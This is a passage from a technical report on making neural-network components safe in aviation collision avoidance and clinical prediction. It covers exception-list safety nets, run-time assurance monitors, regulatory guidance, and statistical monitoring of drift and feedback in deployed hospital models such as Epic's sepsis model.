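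2. Train one network for each of the 40 combinations. Engineers usually hold back some data to test a network on unfamiliar cases. Here they train on every entry, because the aim is to memorise the table.
3. Run the networks at every grid point and compare each advisory with the table's.
4. Store every point where the two differ, together with the correct advisory.
5. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point and look for it among the stored exceptions. If it is there, give the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

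Suppose the table lists "strong left" for an intruder 5,000 feet away, 9 degrees to the right and flying in the opposite direction, but the network outputs "weak left". Step 4 stores that point. An intruder that later appears at 5,200 feet and 11 degrees rounds to the same point, so the system advises a strong left turn.

The combined system matches the table at every grid point no matter how bad the network is, and a worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer.

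### How much memory it saves

Christensen and colleagues compared 120 network designs to find the one that gave the smallest total. The designs varied in the number of hidden layers (two to seven), neurons per layer (25 to 200), activation function (three options) and way of presenting the answers (two options), and each was trained five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best. ReLU did better than two alternatives that often beat it on other tasks. Training the networks to pick the best advisory, instead of reproducing the score of every advisory, cut the typical number of exceptions at least tenfold, particularly in small networks.

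| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Hidden layers and neurons per layer | 3 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Agreement with the table before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
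| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the flight computer's memory. They are about 860 and 18 times smaller than the ACAS X table, which needs four gigabytes.

Those ratios make the method look better than it is, because the ACAS X table covers many more situations. HorizontalCAS, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu allows for speeds up to about 1,000 feet per second. At this reduced scale, a network isn't needed. The safety net returns one advisory per grid point, and a plain list with one byte per point could store the same advisories in about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS.

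The method would save more memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network would have to cover about 130 million grid points for ACAS Xa, the version meant for airliners, and 1.2 billion for ACAS Xu, the unmanned version. They also propose a compact format that takes 13 to 17 bytes per exception instead of 210 to 280. If the number of networks and their error rates stayed the same, the exceptions would take about 440 megabytes for ACAS Xa and 2.2 gigabytes for ACAS Xu, compared with 1.2 and 48 gigabytes for a plain list. ACAS Xa would just fit in 512 megabytes, but ACAS Xu would not. A richer table might also be harder to memorise, and the team warns against treating its results as a size estimate for a certified product.

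### Between the grid points

Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net in 2021 with a different guarantee. According to Christensen and colleagues, their method divided the space between the table's grid points into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. The verifier used bound propagation first, then slower exact methods for the boxes still undecided. Any box without a proof went into the safety net. The two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases.

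That guarantee covers every point in a continuous region, but the proofs took a lot of computation, and the team attempted them only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The German study covered all the times and both systems by checking only grid points. It rounds every input to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, so the network never receives values between them. The guarantee therefore holds for every input, but only in the sense that the system gives the advisory stored for the nearest grid point.

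The nearest point's advisory may be wrong for the actual encounter. HorizontalCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 7,000 feet away, a shift of that size moves its apparent position by about 550 feet. For comparison, aviation authorities count an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near mid-air collision.

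The original table-based systems handle this better because they interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding points. Suppose "strong left" scores 10 and "clear of conflict" scores 0 at 5,000 feet, while at 7,000 feet they score 4 and 5, and the system chooses the option with the highest score. For an intruder at 6,200 feet, interpolation gives 6.4 to the turn and 3 to "clear of conflict", so the system advises the turn. A system that rounds treats the intruder as if it were at 7,000 feet and advises nothing. A finer grid would make such disagreements rarer but use more memory. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee over continuous ranges to future work.

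Checking grid points has an advantage over proof because the comparison in step 3 runs the real network, rounding errors included, whereas a box proof usually concerns an idealised one. If engineers repeat the comparison on the flight computer, they close the implementation gap for those points. On the team's workstation, one VerticalCAS answer took about 46 microseconds, so all 36.5 million would take about half an hour. A flight computer 100 times slower would need about two days.

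### Run-time assurance

Many learned controllers have no reference table, but engineers may still be able to identify dangerous situations and build a simple controller that gets the system out of them. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge.

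The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup provably keeps the vehicle safe. Let $\text{Reach}(s, \Delta)$ be all the states that the vehicle could get to from its present state $s$ before the next check, $\Delta$ seconds later, whatever the network commands. The network stays in control only if

$$\text{Reach}(s, \Delta) \subseteq R.$$

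Otherwise the backup takes over at once. This is safe because the previous check established that the present state would be in $R$. A vehicle that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, as with the safe sets in closed-loop proofs. The proof involves the backup, the monitor and the vehicle's motion but not the network, so the network can be any size and can change after every retraining.

Consider an unmanned aircraft that is descending over flat ground at $v$ feet per second. The backup can accelerate it upwards at $a$, and the network could at worst accelerate it downwards at $b$ until the next check. The aircraft will remain recoverable only if its height satisfies

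$$h > v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}b\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + b\Delta)^2}{2a}.$$

The first two terms are the height it could lose before the next check, and the last is the height it would then lose while pulling up. With $v = 50$ and both accelerations at 10 feet per second squared, the backup needs 125 feet if it acts immediately. A monitor that checks once a second must switch to the backup at 235 feet, and one that checks ten times a second can wait until 135 feet. If the altimeter could be off by 30 feet, each threshold rises by 30 feet.

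The best-known aircraft example protects against pilots' mistakes rather than a network's. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn and the aircraft dived. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the pilot survived. The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

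These rescues are good evidence for the backup and the switch, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little other chance of surviving. They also show why the design can carry over to a learned controller, because the monitor works regardless of why the aircraft is diving. But they don't show how often a network would trigger the backup, and a network that repeatedly steered towards the boundary would depend on it far more than a trained pilot does.

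### The cost of switching too often

A needless switch can itself cause an accident. In the example above, a sudden climb could take the aircraft into traffic overhead. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly triggers once in a million checks. It would then take over needlessly about every 28 hours. If one in 10,000 of those climbs ended in a collision, the monitor would cause 3.6 collisions per million hours, which is 3,600 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure.

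Needless switches also interrupt useful work. An aircraft that inspects crops from 200 feet could not make the descent in the example with the slower monitor, because it would already be below the threshold. Operators who find a system too intrusive may turn it off. The F-16 system's designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, which leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path.

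Engineers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the monitor returns it as soon as the vehicle is inside the boundary, the network may steer straight out again, and control will pass back and forth. A common solution is to wait until the vehicle is well inside.

### When there is nothing to fall back on

Neither design works for object recognition, because a safety net for a camera would need the right answer for every possible image. Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than $10^{240}$ possible versions.

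Run-time assurance fails if the monitor can't detect what the network missed. In a car, a monitor that relies on the same camera and a similar network may miss the same pedestrian. A separate sensor helps with narrower rules. For example, a laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever is ahead, so a monitor can enforce "brake before hitting anything solid" without recognising the object. But the monitor would also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and it couldn't predict that a person on the pavement is about to step into the road.

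Even a collision avoidance system depends on its sensors. The German study assumes that every aircraft in the airspace broadcasts its position. If one doesn't, the table, the network and any monitor that uses the same broadcasts can't detect it.

A network that reads medical scans also has no safe manoeuvre to fall back on. Software can use simple checks to reject an image from an unknown scanner or one with missing data, but it can't detect a cancer that the network has missed in an ordinary-looking mammogram. The only backup is the radiologist, and the network's score may already have influenced their reading.

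### What European aviation guidance asks for

Europe has no finished rules yet on how a manufacturer should show that a learned component is fit to fly. The most detailed guidance is a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the current version, Issue 02, in 2024. EASA asks applicants to quantify how well the network will perform on inputs outside its training data, test it against its requirements, and show that it stays stable and robust throughout its operating domain.

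Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets several of these objectives by design. According to EASA's guidance, statistical limits on a large network's errors are often too loose to be useful. A safety net replaces them with a complete check that leaves no disagreement with the table. This is the team's reading, not an EASA ruling, and it holds only for the grid. If an intruder is beyond the table's limits, a simple range check can raise a warning, but another part of the aircraft has to respond.

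EASA also wants test data that represent the conditions of use, without saying how close the match must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest a scale based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the expected share of cases in each category and $Q$ is the share in the data. It is zero for a perfect match. If half of all intruders should approach from the left but only a fifth of those in the data do, $D$ is 0.22. On the proposed scale, a value below 0.05 is excellent, 0.22 calls for more data from the left, and 0.5 or more is a failure. The thresholds are the team's own rules of thumb. A low average can also hide a rare but dangerous case that the data omit.

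EASA took its first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses on 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

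EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about the draft, describes a provision for an independent "operational oversight system" to do the work of a watchful human. The essay also reports that a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. An oversight system would resemble a run-time monitor and need the same independent sensors and reliable backup.

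In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that the amount of evidence required should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. The same principle applies to AI tools that engineers use. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This would favour AI-written proofs that a separate checker confirms.

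Manufacturers also need an agreed method for producing the evidence. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been working on one since 2019 under the name ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was then planned for June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects worked examples and other supporting documents by the end of June 2027.

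The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C. Aviation grades components from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A wrong collision avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so a network solely responsible for that advice would fall outside the standard.

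A checked fallback may allow a network to be used in a level A function. ARP4754, the existing standard for developing aircraft systems, lets designers share such a function between independent parts if one part meets level A and the other meets at least level C. In principle, a conventional monitor and backup could meet level A while the network meets level C. The designers would have to show that no single fault, such as a bad reading from a shared sensor, could defeat both.

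## Monitoring performance after deployment

A learned component can get worse without anyone changing it. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, starts to serve a different population, or changes how it treats a disease. Engineers call such a change drift, whether it affects the inputs or how they relate to the correct answers.

A monitoring plan specifies what to measure, how to obtain the correct answer for each case (the ground truth), how bad a result must be to raise an alarm, and who responds. Much of the published evidence comes from hospitals.

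### Choosing a measure and finding the answers

Performance measures should reflect the errors that harm people. For a system that reads scans for cancer, these measures are sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and the number of healthy patients it flags by mistake.

Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold, but for the same reason it can hide a serious failure. If a scanner upgrade lowered every score by 20 points, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would flag far fewer cancers at the old threshold.

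A model's predicted risks can also become inaccurate while it still ranks patients correctly by risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates of injury. A doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk would then treat too many or too few people.

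An average can hide a failure in a small group. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% for a tenth of the patients with cancer, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%.

The hardest part of monitoring is often getting ground truth. A biopsy soon settles whether a flagged scan shows cancer, but if the network and the radiologist both judge a scan clear, nobody orders a biopsy. Until the cancers they both missed are found, the hospital overestimates sensitivity. Specialists can reread a random sample of the scans judged clear, but this takes a lot of work. If five scans in every thousand show cancer and the network catches 90% of them, the specialists will reread about 2,000 scans for each missed cancer they find.

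*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists some quicker substitutes for the true answer, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These can be noisy, and their relationship to the true answer can drift too. Another option is to label only the most informative cases, such as those where the model is least certain. This finds errors faster, but the hospital can't treat the sample's error rate as the overall rate, because the model makes more errors on uncertain cases than on typical ones.

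### Changed inputs and lost performance

Because ground truth is slow and expensive to obtain, many monitors check only the inputs. They compare a recent batch with a reference batch and calculate how likely a difference at least that large would be if nothing had changed. Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so the monitor first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as the scores the model gives it.

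Dolin and colleagues keep this question separate from the question of performance. With 0 for the period before deployment and 1 for the period after it, the two hypotheses to test are

$$\text{inputs unchanged: } p_0 = p_1, \qquad \text{performance acceptable: } M_0 - M_1 \le \tau,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the inputs, $M$ is the chosen measure and $\tau$ is the largest fall that the hospital will tolerate. Either hypothesis can fail while the other holds.

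The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment in how changed inputs affect a deployed classifier. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that looks for 14 conditions to study 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after the pandemic began. A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, although the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

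A model can also become less accurate while its inputs look the same, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients, and 20 of them develop it. The hospital then introduces a preventive drug for everyone, and only 10 of the next 100 such patients develop it. The patients' records look the same as before, so an input monitor detects nothing, but the predicted risk is now twice the true risk. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines, which can change the correct label for a patient whose measurements are the same.

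Input monitors also detect some changes more easily than others. Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients in batches of 4,000 images. The combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients over 65. They could not explain the difference. The monitor needed a 40% increase in the proportion of men to detect that shift with 4,000 images, and never came close to detecting it with 500. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. At a very large hospital, a test with enough data will detect differences too small to matter.

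Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm for changes in the inputs to decide when to pay for a new labelled evaluation. This saves money, but a hospital that labels cases only after an alarm will miss any loss of performance that leaves the inputs unchanged, so it still needs to label a sample of cases regularly.

### How long it takes to notice a fall

Take a scan reader with 90% sensitivity in a screening service that sees 20 cancers a week, and suppose that each answer arrives after 30 days. The service wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is about

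$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the result for a single cancer varies at each level of sensitivity.

| | 20 cancers a week | 2 cancers a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect 69 cancers | 3.5 weeks | 35 weeks |
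| Wait for the last answers | 4.3 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| Time from the fall to the result | about 8 weeks | about 39 weeks |
| Extra cancers missed by then | about 16 | about 8 |

The smaller service misses fewer extra cancers in total, but its patients face the higher risk for five times as long. It could pool its results with nine similar services that use the same product. Pooling would cut the wait to eight weeks if the fall affected all ten, but a fall at only one site would hardly change the pooled figure.

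Larger failures take fewer cases to detect. A fall from 90% to 60% can be detected with about ten confirmed cancers, which the larger service collects in half a week. Nearly all the remaining delay comes from waiting for confirmation, so faster confirmation would do more than extra cases to speed up detection of a sudden breakdown.

By the rule of three, even 20 cancers caught in a row are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 15%.

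### Testing every week

The calculation above assumes one test on cases that all date from after the fall. In practice nobody knows when a fall will happen, so the service has to keep testing. If it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

Staff who investigate several false alarms a year may start to ignore them. The service could lower the weekly false-alarm rate to 0.1%, which cuts the yearly figure to 5%, but each test would then need about 160 cancers instead of 69.

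Sequential tests handle this better because they account for repeated checks from the start. One widely used test, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. In this example, the score can go up by 6 points for each cancer the scan reader misses and down by 1 for each it catches, but never below zero. At 90% sensitivity, the changes average $0.1 \times 6 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.3$ points per cancer, so the score usually stays low. At 80%, they average $+0.4$, so the score climbs.

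With an alarm at 56 points, a service that sees 20 cancers a week would have a false alarm in about one year in 20. After a fall to 80%, the alarm would come after an average of about 115 confirmed cancers, which takes just under six weeks, plus the 30-day wait. An alarm at 30 points would come after about 50 confirmed cancers, but the service would have about one false alarm a year. The right choice depends on how the burden of an investigation compares with the harm of several more weeks of missed cancers.

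A hospital that also monitors 20 patient groups and several measures has to account for the extra tests. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the share of alarms that are false when many monitors run at once.

### How quickly hospital models drift

One of the larger studies, by Young and Steele, used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals between 2016 and 2018. According to Guan and colleagues, it followed four models for two and a half years. The models predicted, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. They could stay effective for more than a year after training, but their performance gradually declined and they eventually needed retraining. Cross-validation, a standard way to estimate accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the training data, did not predict how long the models would stay effective. It mixes data from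 different dates, so it can't measure the effect of time.

Guan and colleagues also report strong evidence of decline in five models that predict deaths after heart surgery. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested these models on British patients treated between 2012 and 2019 in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*. A hospital has time to respond to decline over months or years, but a faulty data feed or a new scanner can affect performance immediately, so yearly checks alone are not enough.

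*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested drift alarms and retraining on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers trained a model on records from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within the next two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. The drift monitor needed no ground truth because it compared the distribution of the model's outputs in a moving 14-day window with a reference distribution.

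The monitor detected changes in where patients came from and in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. These changes affected performance much more for some patients than for others. After a change in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another heart test. It also detected none for the pandemic as a whole, but the moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

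The team then compared a fixed model with one that retrained whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Retraining on the previous 60 days of data worked best, and retraining after alarms did better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The paper reports an AUROC improvement of 0.44 over the fixed model during the pandemic, which is hard to accept as a simple difference. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the fixed model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, yet the paper reports scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for most groups of diseases. It is more believable that retraining helped than that it helped this much. The trial was a simulation on past records, so no clinician acted on the predictions.

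### Checking individual cases without ground truth

Some monitors estimate whether each answer is likely to be right. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe one for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five separately trained networks of different designs process the same scan, and the monitor reports how many of them agree with the main product. If few do, the radiologist looks more closely or asks for a second opinion. The method doesn't need access to the product's weights, so a hospital can use it with commercial software.

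Fang and colleagues evaluated it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the product reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy at every prevalence they considered, even after they allowed for false alarms. When the product reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were.

When a product is rarely wrong, a monitor causes more needless reviews for each error it catches. Suppose the product reports no bleed on 1,000 scans and is wrong on 50 of them. A monitor that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones would catch 40 missed bleeds and cause about 48 needless reviews. If the product is wrong on only one of the 1,000 scans, the same monitor would catch at most one missed bleed and cause about 50 needless reviews.

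Networks that learned from similar scans may make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues found that the monitor usually failed on cases that radiologists also find hard, such as very faint bleeds. Its performance varied with patients' age, gender and race, and hospitals need labelled scans to train a version for each new task. The monitor can therefore supplement a labelled sample but not replace it.

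### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the electronic health record company, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers published an external validation, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used, and found that the model performed poorly. Other validations followed, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

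*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons, one of which is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, from the period just after each system switched to it. They ran the first version in the background for comparison.

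| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first had scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital couldn't safely copy another's threshold, because the threshold needed to reach the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites.

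The model's real sensitivity is lower when the last row of the table is taken into account. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit for patients who have no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases means catching only about 42% of all cases.

Measured performance also depends on whether a hospital counts patients or scores. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whose score ever crossed the threshold developed sepsis during their stay. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and only about one high score in 69 came in the four hours before sepsis. A hospital that switched from counting patients to counting scores would record a sharp fall in performance without any change in the model.

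Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. They assessed it on 198,494 visits using three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in research (5,832 cases); 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports (2,366 cases); and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). A monitoring plan therefore has to fix its definition in advance.

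Dutta and colleagues also measured performance weekly and found no drift in the five and a half months of the study. With about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, they would probably have noticed a large drop in performance. But the Maryland models also stayed effective for over a year, so five months without a decline is not strong evidence that their model will last.

The two studies differ on how much the model adds to a doctor's own suspicion. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis seems possible, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In a similar comparison by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. The studies counted scores in different ways, which may explain part of the difference.

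By August 2025, health organisations with 731 hospitals between them used the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### When an alert prevents the event it predicts

Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into 100 with a 40% risk of sepsis and 900 with a 2% risk. Without extra treatment, 40 of the first group and 18 of the second would develop it. The model flags the first group, and doctors treat all of them early, which prevents 30 of the 40 cases.

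| | No early treatment | Early treatment after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases among the 100 flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Sepsis cases among the 900 others | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 40% | 10% |
| Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 69% | 36% |

The model's predictions are as good as before, and treatment guided by them has prevented 30 cases of sepsis. But the monitor records a sharp drop in performance, which grows as treatment prevents more of the cases the model predicted.

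Retraining on these records could do harm, because the new model would learn to treat the warning signs of sepsis as fairly harmless. OR Manager (2023) reports a simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, in which retraining a model after deployment could worsen its performance.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient without an infection, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and that all four sites had already used alerts from the old one.

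The simplest correction is to look only at patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since the alert has not altered their outcomes, but these patients are not typical. Suppose the doctors in the example treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients. Of the 920 untreated patients, 26 develop sepsis (8 flagged and 18 unflagged), a rate of 2.8%. Without alerts, the rate among all 1,000 would have been 5.8%. A monitor tracking the rate in untreated patients would show a large change, although neither the patients nor the model had changed.

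Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose comparing untreated patients only with others who have the same predicted risk. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients in the flagged group develop sepsis, matching the model's prediction of 40%. The method is valid under either of two assumptions.

One assumption is that, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat doesn't depend on how the patient would have fared without treatment. If doctors also consider other facts, the hospital has to record those facts and group patients by them as well. The assumption is strong because a doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient looks ill and treat for that reason.

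The other assumption allows for such hidden reasons but requires their effect to stay constant. Suppose doctors treat the flagged patients who look sickest, and 30% of the untreated patients develop sepsis, whereas 40% of the whole group would have without treatment. If the whole group's risk rises to 50%, the untreated rate rises to 40%. The monitor underestimates the risk but measures its rise correctly, which is enough to raise an alarm. The assumption fails if doctors change their treatment habits, for instance because they have begun to distrust the model. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this happened just as the model began to fail, and the chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%.

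An alternative is to give each untreated patient extra weight. If doctors leave one flagged patient in five untreated, each untreated patient counts five times, and the 8 cases of sepsis become 40. The hospital has to know the probability of treatment for every kind of patient, and that probability changes as doctors learn how far to trust the model. If only one flagged patient in 100 goes untreated, each outcome represents 100 patients and the estimate becomes very unstable. If doctors treat every flagged patient, no method can recover the missing outcomes from the records.

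Heavy reliance on a model makes its failures harder to detect. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below it. When the model's performance changed mainly for high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to raise an alarm than with doctors who ignored the model, because hardly any high-risk patients remained untreated.

A hospital can solve this by withholding the model's alerts for a small random group of patients, if it can justify that ethically. Those patients' outcomes then show what happens without alerts. This is easier to defend early in the model's use, when its benefit is still uncertain, than after it has begun to save lives.

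A correction must also be fast enough to be useful. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, a 2023 paper on choosing between such methods, discusses the view that a monitor should minimise patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as estimate its performance. By that standard, a slightly biased method that raises an alarm in a month may be better than an unbiased one that takes a year.

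Collision avoidance has a similar feedback problem, because when the advice works there is no collision to record. But engineers can replay a recorded encounter in simulation without the advisory and calculate how close the aircraft would have come to each other. Doctors have no equally reliable way to work out what would have happened to a patient without treatment.

### Who responds to an alarm

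An alarm protects patients only if somebody has the authority and the time to act on it. Guan and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alerting model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. Many hospitals have no clear arrangement for such decisions. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that drift was a common problem for its interviewees. One example was a model that worked well for one group of patients and failed for others.

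A workable plan names a person who receives the alarm and a deadline for the first response. That person can start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as a broken data feed, a change in units or a new definition of the condition. If none of these explains the alarm, the hospital needs a safeguard while it investigates, such as a second human reading of every scan or switching the model off. The plan should also say who can switch the model back on. A permanent fix usually means changing the model, which may require a new approval.

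Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't be solely responsible for monitoring. They want policymakers to consider making performance monitoring a condition of deployment for vendors, with oversight from an independent body such as the American College of Radiology. A vendor can compare performance across many hospitals, but it has a commercial incentive to find nothing wrong, which is a good reason for independent oversight.

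A review cited by Dolin and colleagues examined public approval documents for 692 AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 62 (9%) described a prospective study for surveillance after deployment. Some of the other manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in these documents, but a hospital choosing between products can't tell which ones do.

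The FDA also collects reports of harm from medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found many entries missing, vague or inaccurate. The reports also omit how well the training data represent the patients hospitals use the device on. A hospital whose AI software had started to miss cancers on scans would learn little from these reports about whether other hospitals had the same problem.

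## Correcting and re-approving a system in service

When monitoring reveals a fault, the people responsible can restrict where the system operates, change the threshold at which it acts, retrain it or withdraw it. These options differ in how quickly they protect people and how much of the earlier evidence about the system remains valid.

### Restrict, adjust, retrain or withdraw

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator. A sudden, large change in a system that diagnoses or triages patients may justify suspending it immediately, while a slow, small change in a screening system may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

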